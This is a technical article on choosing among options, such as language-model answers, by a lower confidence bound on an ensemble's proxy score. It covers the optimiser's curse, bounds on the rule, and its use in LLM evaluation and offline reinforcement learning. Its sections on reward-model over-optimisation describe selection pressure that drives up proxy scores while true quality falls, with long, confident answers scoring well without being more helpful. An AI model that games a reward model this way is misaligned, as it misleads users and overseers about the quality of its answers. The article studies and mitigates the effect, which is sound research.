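# Selecting by a lower confidence bound on a proxy score: what it costs, what it guarantees and when it helps

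## Choosing by an estimated score: the terms and the problem

Selecting by a lower confidence bound is a method for choosing among options whose true quality can't be observed and has to be estimated. It lowers each estimate in proportion to its uncertainty, then picks the option with the highest result. The method is meant to address a problem with picking the option with the highest estimate, which is that the estimate is usually too high and the option is sometimes a poor one.

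Suppose a language model has written N answers to the same question and the user will see only one of them. Each answer is an *option*, written x. Its *true score*, t(x), is how good the answer is by the standard that matters, such as the rating a careful expert would give it with unlimited time. The true score is unknown when the system chooses, so the system uses a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in. Here the proxy score comes from a *reward model*, a second model that developers train on preferences between answers, usually people's, so that it can score new ones. Sampling N answers, scoring each and returning the one with the highest score is called *best-of-N*. OpenAI reports in a post on the mathematics of best-of-N that it can compete with more complex methods. A version of WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web, did better when it returned the best of 64 answers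 than when it was tuned with reinforcement learning, though perhaps partly because 64 attempts visit many more websites.

A single reward model gives one score per answer and no measure of how reliable that score is. An *ensemble*, which is several models trained for the same scoring task, gives both the average of its members' scores, or *mean score*, μ(x), and their spread, the *standard deviation*, σ(x). Other ways of obtaining σ measure different things, so its meaning depends on the method used. The *mean-maximising choice* is the answer with the largest μ(x). Its *regret* is the true score of the best available answer minus the true score of the answer chosen. If the best of the N answers has a true score of 8 and the chosen answer has a true score of 6, the regret is 2.

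### Why the winner looks too good

Suppose 100 answers all have a true score of 0, and a reward model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the 100 tends to be too high. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum of n such draws as (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which is 2.50 for n = 100. The top-scoring answer is therefore overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, entirely because it was selected for its high score.

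Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several courses of action and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Their figures, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), put the expected overestimate for equally good options at 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Going from ten options to a hundred adds only about one more standard deviation, so the overestimate grows slowly with the number of options.

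It does not depend on the normal distribution or on the options being equal. Write x̂ for the option with the highest estimate and x* for the one that is truly best. Then

μ(x̂) − t(x̂) ≥ μ(x̂) − t(x*) ≥ μ(x*) − t(x*).

The first step holds because x* has the higher true score, and the second holds because x̂ has the higher estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the first expression averages at least zero.

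An overestimate doesn't always mean a bad choice, though. With the 100 equal answers, the regret is exactly zero because any of them would have done as well, and the only harm is disappointment. The curse weakens when the options differ. For three options with true scores spaced Δ apart and the same unit noise, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time at Δ = 1 and 98% of the time at Δ = 3. The expected overestimate falls from 0.85 at Δ = 0 to 0.54 at Δ = 1 and 0.07 at Δ = 3. (The 2006 paper printed 0.22 for the middle figure; Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation.) Errors shared by all the options also do less harm, because they shift every estimate equally and don't change the ranking.

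The problem is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. If ten of the 100 equally good answers are of an unfamiliar kind, on which the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, one of those ten gets the highest score about nine times in ten, and the winner's score is now too high by at least 4.6 on average. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, gives an example in which the noisier options are also worse. Five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have noise of $2; five others are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have noise of $100. One of the five bad actions gets the highest estimate about 90% of the time, so the average regret is about $27.

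Equal noise has no such effect on the ranking. A penalty on uncertainty can change the choice only if the uncertainty differs between options, because marking every estimate down by the same amount leaves the same winner. Arbital concedes, crediting Scott Garrabrant, that taking the highest proxy score is still the best available strategy when true and proxy scores are jointly normal and positively correlated.

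### What the standard deviation measures

"Uncertainty" can mean two different things here. Suppose ten people are asked whether answer A is better than answer B, and six say yes. The estimated share of all people who prefer A is 60%, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. With a thousand replies, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points. Statisticians call this uncertainty about the true share epistemic. They call the disagreement between people aleatoric uncertainty, and collecting more replies does not reduce it. If 40% of people prefer B, a larger sample only measures that share more precisely.

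Smith and Winkler made a similar distinction for decisions. Their true value is the expected value that an unlimited analysis would find, and the actual outcome is a random draw around it. More analysis brings the estimate closer to the true value but does not reduce the randomness of the outcome.

The optimiser's curse concerns the first kind, the gap between the estimate and the true score. If the true score of an answer is its average rating over all users, then using a σ that measures disagreement among raters would penalise a divisive answer even when its average is known precisely. Someone might want to penalise divisive answers, but that is a different aim from guarding against overestimates.

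### Over-optimisation of reward models

Equal noise can, at worst, make the chosen answer's true score fall short of its proxy score. But experiments with reward models found that, past a certain point, harder selection lowers the true score of the chosen answers while their proxy score keeps rising. This is called *over-optimisation*. In lecture slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert says that users see it as long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

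Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure overoptimization carefully. The measurement needs true scores for a huge number of answers, and human labels are expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and defined its output as the true score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on nine tenths of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. Then they selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold scores of those answers.

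They applied pressure with best-of-N, for N up to 60,000, and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the answering model itself to raise the proxy score. They measured the pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's, in units called nats. For best-of-N, the divergence equals ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6 nats at N = 1,000 and 10 at N = 60,000.

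Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under best-of-N followed d(α − βd), a parabola with its peak at d = α/(2β), and under reinforcement learning it followed d(α − β log d). The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then ran the experiment to 60,000, so the formula correctly predicted the results at larger N. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Rather surprisingly, a larger answering model did not over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

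The optimiser's curse in its simplest form cannot explain the fall. If the true scores are normal and the proxy adds independent normal noise, each extra point of proxy score still brings, on average, a fixed positive fraction of a point of true score. That fraction is the variance of the true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. Noise then makes selection less effective, but selecting for a higher proxy score never lowers the true score on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, the proxy score may keep rising with length well after extra length has stopped helping.

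They acknowledge that the gold model is itself a stand-in, so the experiment does not measure the gap between the labels people give and what those people actually want. They also warn that reward models may be so similar to one another that a synthetic judge behaves differently from a human one.

The 2022 formulas don't show how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues varied that amount but found no clean law. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence budget in nats. The theory assumes that the true scores are independent normal draws with standard deviation s. Under that assumption, no way of using the data to choose answers can gain more than s√(2 min{K, ln(1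 + 2pM)}), where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), the data can't support any further gain, and more selection only risks over-optimisation.

To test this they used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached with N up to 8,192. A straight line in √log M accounted for 97–99% of the variation in those peaks when the labels were noiseless and about 95–96% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy a line in log M fit just as well, so the exact form of the relationship is less certain than the fact that the peaks rise slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%. In the noisy runs a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. Aouad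 and colleagues suspect that such noise takes more comparisons to average out, so the uncertainty it adds is the kind that more data can remove.

In practice, the safe amount of selection no longer has to be found separately for each proxy, because it should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data the proxy is based on. However, the theorem only gives an upper bound on the gain and does not derive the decline after the peak. The judge was also a model, and the result has not yet been tested with human preferences.

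### Five answers and a flawed proxy

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a case small enough to calculate exactly. A model can produce only five outputs:

| Output | Probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy is nearly right about a, b and c, which make up 96% of what the model produces. It badly overrates the two rare outputs. Best-of-N returns an output when it has the highest proxy reward among the N samples. If F is the probability that one sample is that output or a lower-ranked one, and F′ the probability that it ranks strictly lower, best-of-N returns the output with probability Fᴺ − F′ᴺ. Putting the numbers in gives these averages:

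| N | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 16 | 0.854 | 0.626 |
| 64 | 0.933 | 0.354 |
| 256 | 0.978 | 0.183 |
| 1,024 | 1.000 | 0.102 |

At first, extra samples mostly turn up output c, which is both good and highly rated. After N = 8 they increasingly turn up d, and then e, and the true reward falls towards 0.10, well below the 0.31 from a single unselected sample. The scoring has no random noise. The proxy's errors are fixed, and an evaluator who tested it on ordinary samples would rarely see them. The true reward doesn't always rise at first. Wahi also tries a proxy that overrates the common output a, and selection then lowers the true reward from the start.

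The lower-confidence-bound (LCB) rule is to choose the option with the largest μ(x) − kσ(x), where the *penalty multiplier* k sets how many standard deviations to subtract from the mean. Suppose the proxy rewards in the first table are the means of an ensemble whose members have seen many answers like a, b and c. Their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05 on those answers, but 0.30 on d and 0.50 on e. With k = 1, c is left with 0.75, d with 0.62 and e with 0.50, so the rule chooses c, the best answer, even though e has a higher mean score (1.00 against 0.80). If all the members overrate e in the same way, which is a *shared error*, their spread on e is small and the rule still chooses e.

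## The rule and the most it can cost in mean score

The LCB rule sometimes passes over the option with the highest mean score in favour of one with a lower mean and a smaller standard deviation. A two-line argument limits how much mean score this can cost. Write g for the mean-maximising choice and l for the LCB choice with a penalty multiplier k > 0. Each is the best option by its own criterion, so

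μ(l) ≤ μ(g) and μ(g) − kσ(g) ≤ μ(l) − kσ(l).

Rearranging the second inequality and combining it with the first gives

0 ≤ μ(g) − μ(l) ≤ k(σ(g) − σ(l)).

Selecting by the lower confidence bound (LCB) lowers the mean score by at most k times the reduction in standard deviation. With k = 1, if the LCB choice has a standard deviation 0.12 below that of the mean-maximising choice g, its mean is at most 0.12 lower. Because standard deviations can't be negative, the loss in mean score also can't exceed kσ(g), which depends only on k and g.

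The argument does not depend on how the errors are distributed, whether they are independent, how many options there are or how σ was estimated. It would hold for any two numbers attached to each option.

### What follows from the inequality

The second inequality holds for every option x on the list, not only for g, because l has the highest penalised score of all. So for every x,

μ(x) − μ(l) ≤ k(σ(x) − σ(l)).

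If x is g, the left side is at least zero, so the right side is too. Therefore σ(l) ≤ σ(g), which means the LCB choice is never more uncertain than the mean-maximising choice.

If x is no more uncertain than l, the right side is zero or negative, so μ(x) can't exceed μ(l). Capping the standard deviation at σ(l) and then maximising the mean would therefore select the LCB choice or an option with the same mean.

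The effect of raising k takes one more step. Let l₁ be the choice at k₁ and l₂ the choice at a larger multiplier k₂. Applying the inequality once at each multiplier gives

k₁(σ(l₁) − σ(l₂)) ≤ μ(l₁) − μ(l₂) ≤ k₂(σ(l₁) − σ(l₂)).

Since k₁ < k₂, the left end can be no larger than the right end only if σ(l₁) ≥ σ(l₂). The left end is then zero or positive, so μ(l₁) ≥ μ(l₂). Raising k therefore never raises the mean or the standard deviation of the chosen option. Ties aside, once raising k has changed the chosen option, raising it further never brings the earlier option back.

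With a very long list, or a continuous range of designs, a search may only come close to the highest penalised score. If it returns an option l′ whose penalised score is within ε of the best, the same steps give

μ(g) − μ(l′) ≤ k(σ(g) − σ(l′)) + ε.

The approximation adds at most ε to the maximum loss in mean score. It also weakens the guarantee on uncertainty, because σ(l′) can now exceed σ(g) by up to ε/k. This margin is small when k is large, but it is 0.2 when ε = 0.02 and k = 0.1, which could be more than the whole range of standard deviations on the list.

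The bound on the cost is also as tight as a bound of this kind can be. The gap between it and the actual cost equals l's lead over g in penalised score:

k(σ(g) − σ(l)) − (μ(g) − μ(l)) = [μ(l) − kσ(l)] − [μ(g) − kσ(g)].

When g and l tie, the lead is zero and the cost equals the bound exactly.

### Five options

Suppose an ensemble has scored five answers. The table gives their means and standard deviations, and their penalised scores at three values of k.

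| Option | μ | σ | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Score at k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| E | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

A has the highest mean. Two options tie when k equals the difference in their means divided by the difference in their standard deviations. The choice therefore moves from A to B at k = 0.04/0.12 = 1/3, from B to C at k = 0.06/0.05 = 1.2, and from C to D at k = 0.10/0.02 = 5.

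At k = 1 the rule selects B and gives up 0.04 of mean score, which is 0.08 less than the bound of 0.12. That 0.08 is B's lead over A in penalised score (0.68 against 0.60). At k = 1/3, A and B tie, and the bound is 1/3 × 0.12 = 0.04, equal to the loss in mean score from switching to B.

The bound becomes loose when k is large. At k = 6 the rule chooses D, which lowers the mean score by 0.20, but the bound is 6 × 0.19 = 1.14, more than the highest mean on the list. The exact loss can be calculated from the switch points. Each switch happens at a tie, so it lowers the mean score by the value of k at the switch times the uncertainty it removes. The three losses add up to 1/3 × 0.12 + 1.2 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.20. The loss per unit of uncertainty removed rises quickly here, since removing the first 0.12 lowers the mean score by 0.04 and removing the last 0.02 lowers it by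 0.10.

### An option that no multiplier selects

The rule never selects option E, although no other option has both a higher mean and lower uncertainty. A and B have higher means but are more uncertain, and C and D are less uncertain but have lower means. E's penalised score is higher than C's only when k is below 0.5 and higher than B's only when k is above 4, so no value of k puts E ahead of both.

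A plot of μ against σ shows the reason. All the points with the same penalised score s lie on the line μ = s + kσ, which has slope k. The LCB rule picks the last option that a line of this slope touches as it slides upwards. As k grows, the line gets steeper and the last option it touches moves left, from A to B, C and then D. The segments joining these four options form the upper boundary of the points. At σ = 0.07 the segment from C to B has a height of 0.748. E lies 0.028 below it, so any line through E passes below B or C, and E is never the last option touched.

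Such options are familiar in multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with several goals. The LCB rule maximises a weighted sum of two goals, a high μ and a low σ, with weights 1 and k. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a language-model interface for multi-objective problems, calls a point *unsupported* if no other point beats it on every goal but no weighted sum selects it. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) locates these points in the interior of the convex hull, the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around all the points, and the supported ones on its boundary. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on the design of structures, gives a theorem that an option that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is always efficient, meaning that no other option improves on it in one respect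 without being worse in another. The converse holds when the attainable combinations form a convex set, but a list of five separate answers does not form one.

In finance the attainable set has no such gaps, because an investor can split money between securities. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, proposed that investors should want high expected return and low variance, and should consider only the portfolios with the least variance for their expected return or more, and the highest expected return for their variance or less. If B and C were securities with the means and standard deviations in the table, a portfolio with 80% in B and 20% in C would have an expected return of 0.748 and a standard deviation of 0.07 if the two returns moved exactly together, or about 0.064 if they were uncorrelated. An investor would have no reason to hold E alone. Markowitz showed that these efficient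 portfolios form a series of connected line segments, from the one with the least variance to the one with the highest expected return.

A system that has to return one answer can't combine four fifths of B with one fifth of C. It could pick B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2, which would also average 0.748, but the random choice would add uncertainty and bring the overall standard deviation to about 0.077. E remains a real alternative, with a lower mean and slightly less uncertainty.

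Farms face a similar problem, because machinery, buildings and land come only in whole units. Robison and Barry, in *Adapting Portfolio Theory for Asset Indivisibility*, compared a farm's best combinations of risk and return with and without one indivisible asset. The two curves cross, which leaves what they call a "bubble or scallop" in the frontier. A straight line can't touch the frontier inside that dent, for the same reason it can't touch E.

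They analysed the choice with a criterion from Baumol (1963), in *An Expected Gain-Confidence Limit Criterion for Portfolio Selection*. Baumol objected that a high standard deviation doesn't always make an investment unsafe, because its floor, which he measured as the expected value minus K standard deviations, can still be high if the expected value is high enough. The LCB rule maximises this same quantity, but Baumol used it to shorten the list. His criterion discards a portfolio if another has a higher expected value and a floor at least as high, and the investor chooses among the rest. With a multiplier of 1, it would keep only A and B from the table. It would discard E because B has a higher mean and a higher floor (0.68 against 0.65), and B's floor is higher than E's at every multiplier below 4.

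For most purposes, then, the rule loses little by never choosing E. But this matters to someone with a fixed limit on uncertainty. If that limit is a standard deviation of 0.07, E is the best available option, and the rule doesn't choose it at any value of k.

### From estimates to expected regret

The bound on the loss in mean score compares estimates with each other, so it is informative about the true score only if the estimates are sound. In Wahi's example, switching from output e to output c lowered the mean score by 0.20, within the bound of 0.45, and raised the true reward from 0.10 to 0.90. If a shared error kept the rule on e, the loss in mean score and the bound would both be zero, but the regret in true reward would be 0.80.

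The inequality does become a statement about regret if μ and σ come from a correct Bayesian model. Such a model starts from a prior, a probability distribution for each option's true score before any data come in, and updates it to a posterior as the data arrive. The posterior mean then serves as μ and the posterior standard deviation as σ. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, work out this version for k = 1. Given the data, the expected regret R of choosing an option x is

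R(x) = E[highest true score | data] − μ(x).

The first term is the same whichever option the evaluator picks. The difference in expected regret between two options is therefore just the difference in their posterior means, and the cost bound becomes

0 ≤ R(l) − R(g) ≤ σ(g) − σ(l).

The extra expected regret is at most the reduction in posterior standard deviation. The proof assumes finite variances but not normal distributions. The left-hand inequality means that, if the model is right, the penalty can't reduce expected regret, because choosing the highest posterior mean already minimises it. The LCB rule instead minimises R(x) + σ(x), which trades some extra expected regret for more certainty about the option it recommends.

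Xie and colleagues also limit the regret itself, not only its average, on the further assumption that every posterior is normal. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the LCB choice is at most

(b + 1)σ(x*) + (b − 1)σ(l), with b = √(2 ln(2n/δ)),

where n is the number of options and x* is the truly best one. With that probability, every true score lies within b standard deviations of its posterior mean. The inequality from earlier, applied to x*, then limits how far the mean of x* can exceed the mean of l. For 122 options and δ = 0.05, b is about 4.1, so even if both standard deviations are as small as 0.02 the bound is about 0.16. That is a wide margin on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger coefficient also falls on the uncertainty of x*, which the choice of l can't reduce.

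### Recommending a model after partial testing

Xie and colleagues developed these results to help developers choose a configuration of a language model, meaning a combination of model, prompt and settings such as temperature. Developers would normally run every candidate on every question of a benchmark, which is expensive. Instead, an evaluator tests the candidates on some of the questions and recommends one from the incomplete results. The true score here is a configuration's average over the full benchmark, and σ is the posterior uncertainty about that average.

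Their method, GittinsEval, uses a Gittins index to choose which configuration to test next. A configuration's index is the value an alternative would need before taking it became better than continuing to test the configuration. The index is higher for configurations that look promising, are still uncertain or take few resources to run. Testing therefore favours uncertain configurations, while the recommendation rule marks them down. This is consistent because another test can show whether an uncertain configuration is good, whereas a developer bears the consequences of a bad recommendation.

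The classical proof that this way of testing is optimal applies only if the evaluator finishes testing a configuration before recommending it. Xie and colleagues added the LCB rule with k = 1 to allow earlier recommendations. The rule doesn't affect which configurations the method tests or when testing stops, so they could compare recommendation rules on the same test results.

An example calculated with their formulas shows the penalty's effect. Their general prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so on a benchmark of 1,000 questions an untested configuration has a μ of 0.50 and a σ of 0.20. A configuration that has answered 40 of its first 100 questions correctly has a μ of about 0.41 and a σ of about 0.05. The mean-maximising rule recommends the untested configuration. The LCB rule recommends the tested one, because its lower confidence bound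 is 0.36 and the untested one's is 0.30. According to the model, this adds about 0.09 to the expected regret, and the upper bound on the addition is 0.15.

But the model can be wrong. On a hard benchmark where a typical configuration scores about 0.2, the model's prior is far too high for untested configurations. An untested configuration ranks first until it drops after one batch of questions, and then another untested one replaces it. Xie and colleagues give this as the reason for the penalty, which they describe as a way to stabilise recommendations, not as a guarantee of confidence.

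They tested the method on stored answers, so they knew every configuration's full-benchmark average and could compute the regret exactly. The data covered four benchmarks:

- GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with 122 configurations and 1,000 questions.
- PIQA, which tests physical common sense, with 103 configurations and 1,000 questions.
- AlpacaEval, which scores answers to 805 instructions by comparing them with those of a reference model, with 152 models.
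- MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, with 1,500 configurations per subject, made up of 15 models and 100 prompt templates.

The evaluator could spend up to 10% of the cost of testing everything. GittinsEval as a whole often reached near-zero regret after spending 1–2% of that cost, but Xie and colleagues used the same benchmarks to help choose its batch sizes and its trade-off between cost and quality. The GSM8K and PIQA configurations also came from small, older models such as GPT-2 and Mistral-7B.

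They report one GSM8K run in detail for the recommendation rule on its own. They ran it with the general prior and again with a prior suited to the benchmark; this second prior had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows regret averaged over the whole budget of 12,200 evaluations.

| Prior | Recommendation rule | Changes of recommendation | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Highest posterior mean | 139 | 0.0482 |
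| General | LCB, k = 1 | 38 | 0.0290 |
| Suited to GSM8K | Highest posterior mean | 49 | 0.0313 |
| Suited to GSM8K | LCB, k = 1 | 37 | 0.0318 |

Under the general prior, the penalty cut mean regret by about 40% and removed most of the changes in the recommendation. Under the better prior, it still made the recommendation somewhat steadier but slightly increased regret. This fits the theory, in which the penalty can reduce regret only by correcting for an error in the model, here the optimistic prior. All four versions had zero regret by the end of the budget, so the differences in regret are limited to early recommendations. These results come from a single run, which Xie and colleagues picked because the effect on stability was particularly clear. The better prior was also based partly on the average scores in the stored answers, so a developer with a new benchmark would have to get that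 information from related tasks or a separate sample.

A broader comparison covered all 57 MMLU subjects, GSM8K and PIQA, with 20 random repetitions on each set of stored answers. Xie and colleagues applied three selection rules to the same test results: the highest observed average, the highest posterior mean and the LCB rule. They did this for GittinsEval and for a version of FormatSpread, an earlier method that draws a random score from each configuration's posterior and tests the configuration with the highest draw.

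Choosing by observed average often led to high or sharply fluctuating regret, especially on MMLU. With 1,500 candidates and batches as small as two questions, some configurations will get every question right by luck. Under the general prior, two correct answers out of two on a 100-question subject give a posterior mean of only about 0.63, because the prior has most of the weight. Switching from observed averages to posterior means, without any penalty, removed much of the regret in many of the comparisons.

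The penalty added a smaller benefit, which depended on the setting. This benefit was clearest for GittinsEval with the general prior when configurations differed in price, on GSM8K and on the hard MMLU subjects with the most questions, though there are only two such subjects. For GittinsEval with the better priors, and for FormatSpread with either kind of prior, selecting by the LCB gave nearly the same regret as selecting by the highest posterior mean.

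## What the rule guarantees about the true score

The bound on the loss in mean score can't limit the regret without an assumption linking the estimates to the true scores. The usual one is *coverage*, which means that every true score lies within k standard deviations of its mean score:

μ(x) − kσ(x) ≤ t(x) ≤ μ(x) + kσ(x) for every option x.

If coverage holds, the regret of the LCB choice l is at most 2kσ(x*), where x* is the truly best option. The regret of the mean-maximising choice g is at most k(σ(x*) + σ(g)). Neither bound requires a prior or a normal distribution.

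### Proving the two bounds

The proof for the LCB choice has three steps:

1. The true score of l is at least its penalised score: t(l) ≥ μ(l) − kσ(l).
2. No option has a higher penalised score than l: μ(l) − kσ(l) ≥ μ(x*) − kσ(x*).
3. The mean score of x* is at most kσ(x*) below its true score: μ(x*) ≥ t(x*) − kσ(x*).

Putting them together gives t(l) ≥ t(x*) − 2kσ(x*), which is the bound.

For the mean-maximising choice, the middle step compares means instead of penalised scores:

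t(g) ≥ μ(g) − kσ(g) ≥ μ(x*) − kσ(g) ≥ t(x*) − kσ(x*) − kσ(g).

The LCB rule has the smaller bound exactly when σ(x*) < σ(g), meaning that the best option is measured more precisely than the apparent winner. Both bounds are upper limits, so the rule with the smaller bound can still make the worse choice in a particular case.

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give the same short proof of the LCB bound. They believe the result was already folklore, though they could not find an earlier paper that states it.

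Both bounds are special cases of a more general one. Suppose the true scores lie within b standard deviations of the means, but the rule subtracts k standard deviations. Coverage gives t(x*) − t(l) ≤ μ(x*) − μ(l) + b(σ(x*) + σ(l)), and the inequality from the previous section gives μ(x*) − μ(l) ≤ k(σ(x*) − σ(l)). Adding them,

t(x*) − t(l) ≤ (b + k)σ(x*) + (b − k)σ(l).

Setting k = b gives the LCB bound, k = 0 gives the mean-maximising bound, and k = 1 gives the bound of Xie and colleagues. If the penalty is smaller than coverage requires, the chosen option's uncertainty stays in the bound, and if it is larger than required, the best option's uncertainty gets more weight.

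The argument also works with any other option in place of x*. For every x, t(l) ≥ t(x) − 2kσ(x), so the regret is at most the smallest value of t(x*) − t(x) + 2kσ(x) over the list. This bound is small if some option nearly as good as x* is well measured, even if x* itself isn't. Xiao and colleagues credit this stronger form to Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare's *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020).

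Someone using the rule can't calculate 2kσ(x*), because they don't know which option is x*, but they can calculate μ(l) − kσ(l), which is a lower limit on t(l), the true score of their choice. The rule picks the option for which this limit is highest.

### What happens when coverage fails

Coverage rules out overestimates and underestimates larger than kσ(x). The first step of the proof requires only the limit on overestimates for the chosen option, but because the choice isn't known in advance, that limit has to hold for every option that might be chosen. The third step requires only the limit on underestimates for x*, so the guarantee still holds if other options are underestimated by more than kσ(x).

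The mean-maximising proof uses the same two limits, with g in place of l.

If x* is underrated by e more than coverage allows, the LCB bound rises by e. The bound also rises by e if another option is overrated by e more than coverage allows and the rule chooses it. The excess makes that choice more likely because it raises the option's penalised score. Intervals that are each right 95% of the time are therefore not enough to guarantee the original bound. If their errors fall equally on both sides, about 2.5 options in every 100 have a true score below the lower limit, and the rule may well pick one of them.

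Wahi's five outputs show both situations. With the standard deviations assumed earlier (0.05 for outputs a, b and c, 0.30 for d and 0.50 for e), coverage holds for all five at k = 2. The rule chooses c, the best output, so its regret is zero, and the bound on its regret is 0.20. Maximising the mean chooses e, which has a regret of 0.80 and a bound of 1.10.

If a shared error reduced e's standard deviation to 0.05, coverage would fail only for e, but the rule would choose e. The regret would be 0.80, four times the bound of 0.20.

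### One well-tested option among a hundred

Suppose an evaluator has 100 options and each test of an option gives 0 or 1. One option has a true score of 0.6, and the evaluator has tested it 1,000 times. The other 99 have true scores of 0.5, and the evaluator has tested each of them once.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent outcomes between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. With n options, T(x) tests of option x and a total failure probability of δ, it gives an interval of

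μ(x) ± √(ln(2n/δ) / (2T(x))).

The half-width of this interval replaces kσ(x). For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.064 for the well-tested option and 2.04 for each of the others. True scores lie between 0 and 1, so an interval of ±2.04 gives no information.

About half of the 99 options will have an average of 1, and the well-tested option will have an average near 0.6. The chance that none of the 99 scores 1 is 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 1 in 10³⁰. The highest average therefore almost certainly belongs to an option with one test, and the regret is 0.1.

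The LCB rule gives the well-tested option a penalised score of about 0.6 − 0.064 = 0.54. None of the others can score above 1 − 2.04 = −1.04, so the rule chooses the well-tested option and has no regret. Its regret bound is 2 × 0.064 = 0.13. The bound for the mean-maximising choice is 0.064 + 2.04 = 2.10, which is no use because regret can't exceed 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The stronger form of the bound is useful if one of the 99 has a true score of 0.62. That option is then the best, and 2kσ(x*) is about 4.1, but comparison with the well-tested option still limits the regret to 0.02 + 0.13 = 0.15.

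A much smaller penalty would have been enough to make the right choice here. A single outcome of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average of 1,000 outcomes has a standard deviation of at most 0.016. With these maximum values as σ, the rule switches to the well-tested option at k ≈ 0.83, whereas the Hoeffding intervals correspond to k ≈ 4.1. The Hoeffding value is larger because its guarantee covers all 100 options at once.

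The intervals can be slightly narrower, because the proof needs only 100 one-sided limits instead of 200. It needs a limit on underestimation for x* and a limit on overestimation for each of the other 99 options. It needs no limit on overestimation for x*, because the regret is zero if the rule chooses x*. This reduces the half-width for the well-tested option from 0.064 to 0.062.

The rule would have chosen the well-tested option even if all 1,000 of its tests had given 0, because −0.064 is still higher than −1.04. The choice here depends only on the number of tests. If the true scores were swapped, with 0.5 for the well-tested option and 0.6 for the rest, the LCB rule would have a regret of 0.1 and the mean-maximising rule would have none.

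### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning studies how to choose actions using only existing data. Its simplest case is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which each option gives a random reward and the aim is to pick the one with the highest average reward. Choosing among the 100 options above is a problem of this kind.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes the data by a coverage constant, C*. This is any number at least as large as 1/p(x*), where p(x*) is the share of tests that go to the best option on average. At C* = 1, every test is of the best option, as if an expert had chosen what to test. At C* = 100, the best option may get only 1% of the tests. The constant doesn't depend on how the other tests are divided.

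For rewards between 0 and 1, T tests in total and T ≥ 8C* ln(1/δ), they prove that the regret of the LCB choice is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, at most

2√(C* ln(2n/δ) / T).

This follows from 2kσ(x*). The best option gets at least T/C* tests on average, and at least half that number except with probability δ. Using T/(2C*) as the number of tests in the Hoeffding half-width and doubling the result gives the formula. Halving the best option's share of the tests has the same effect on the bound as halving the whole dataset.

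If the tests of the 100 options had been drawn at random in the same proportions, C* would be about 1.1, and at δ = 0.05 the theorem would limit the regret to 0.18. The limit from the actual counts was 0.13, which is lower because the theorem allows for the best option getting only half its expected tests.

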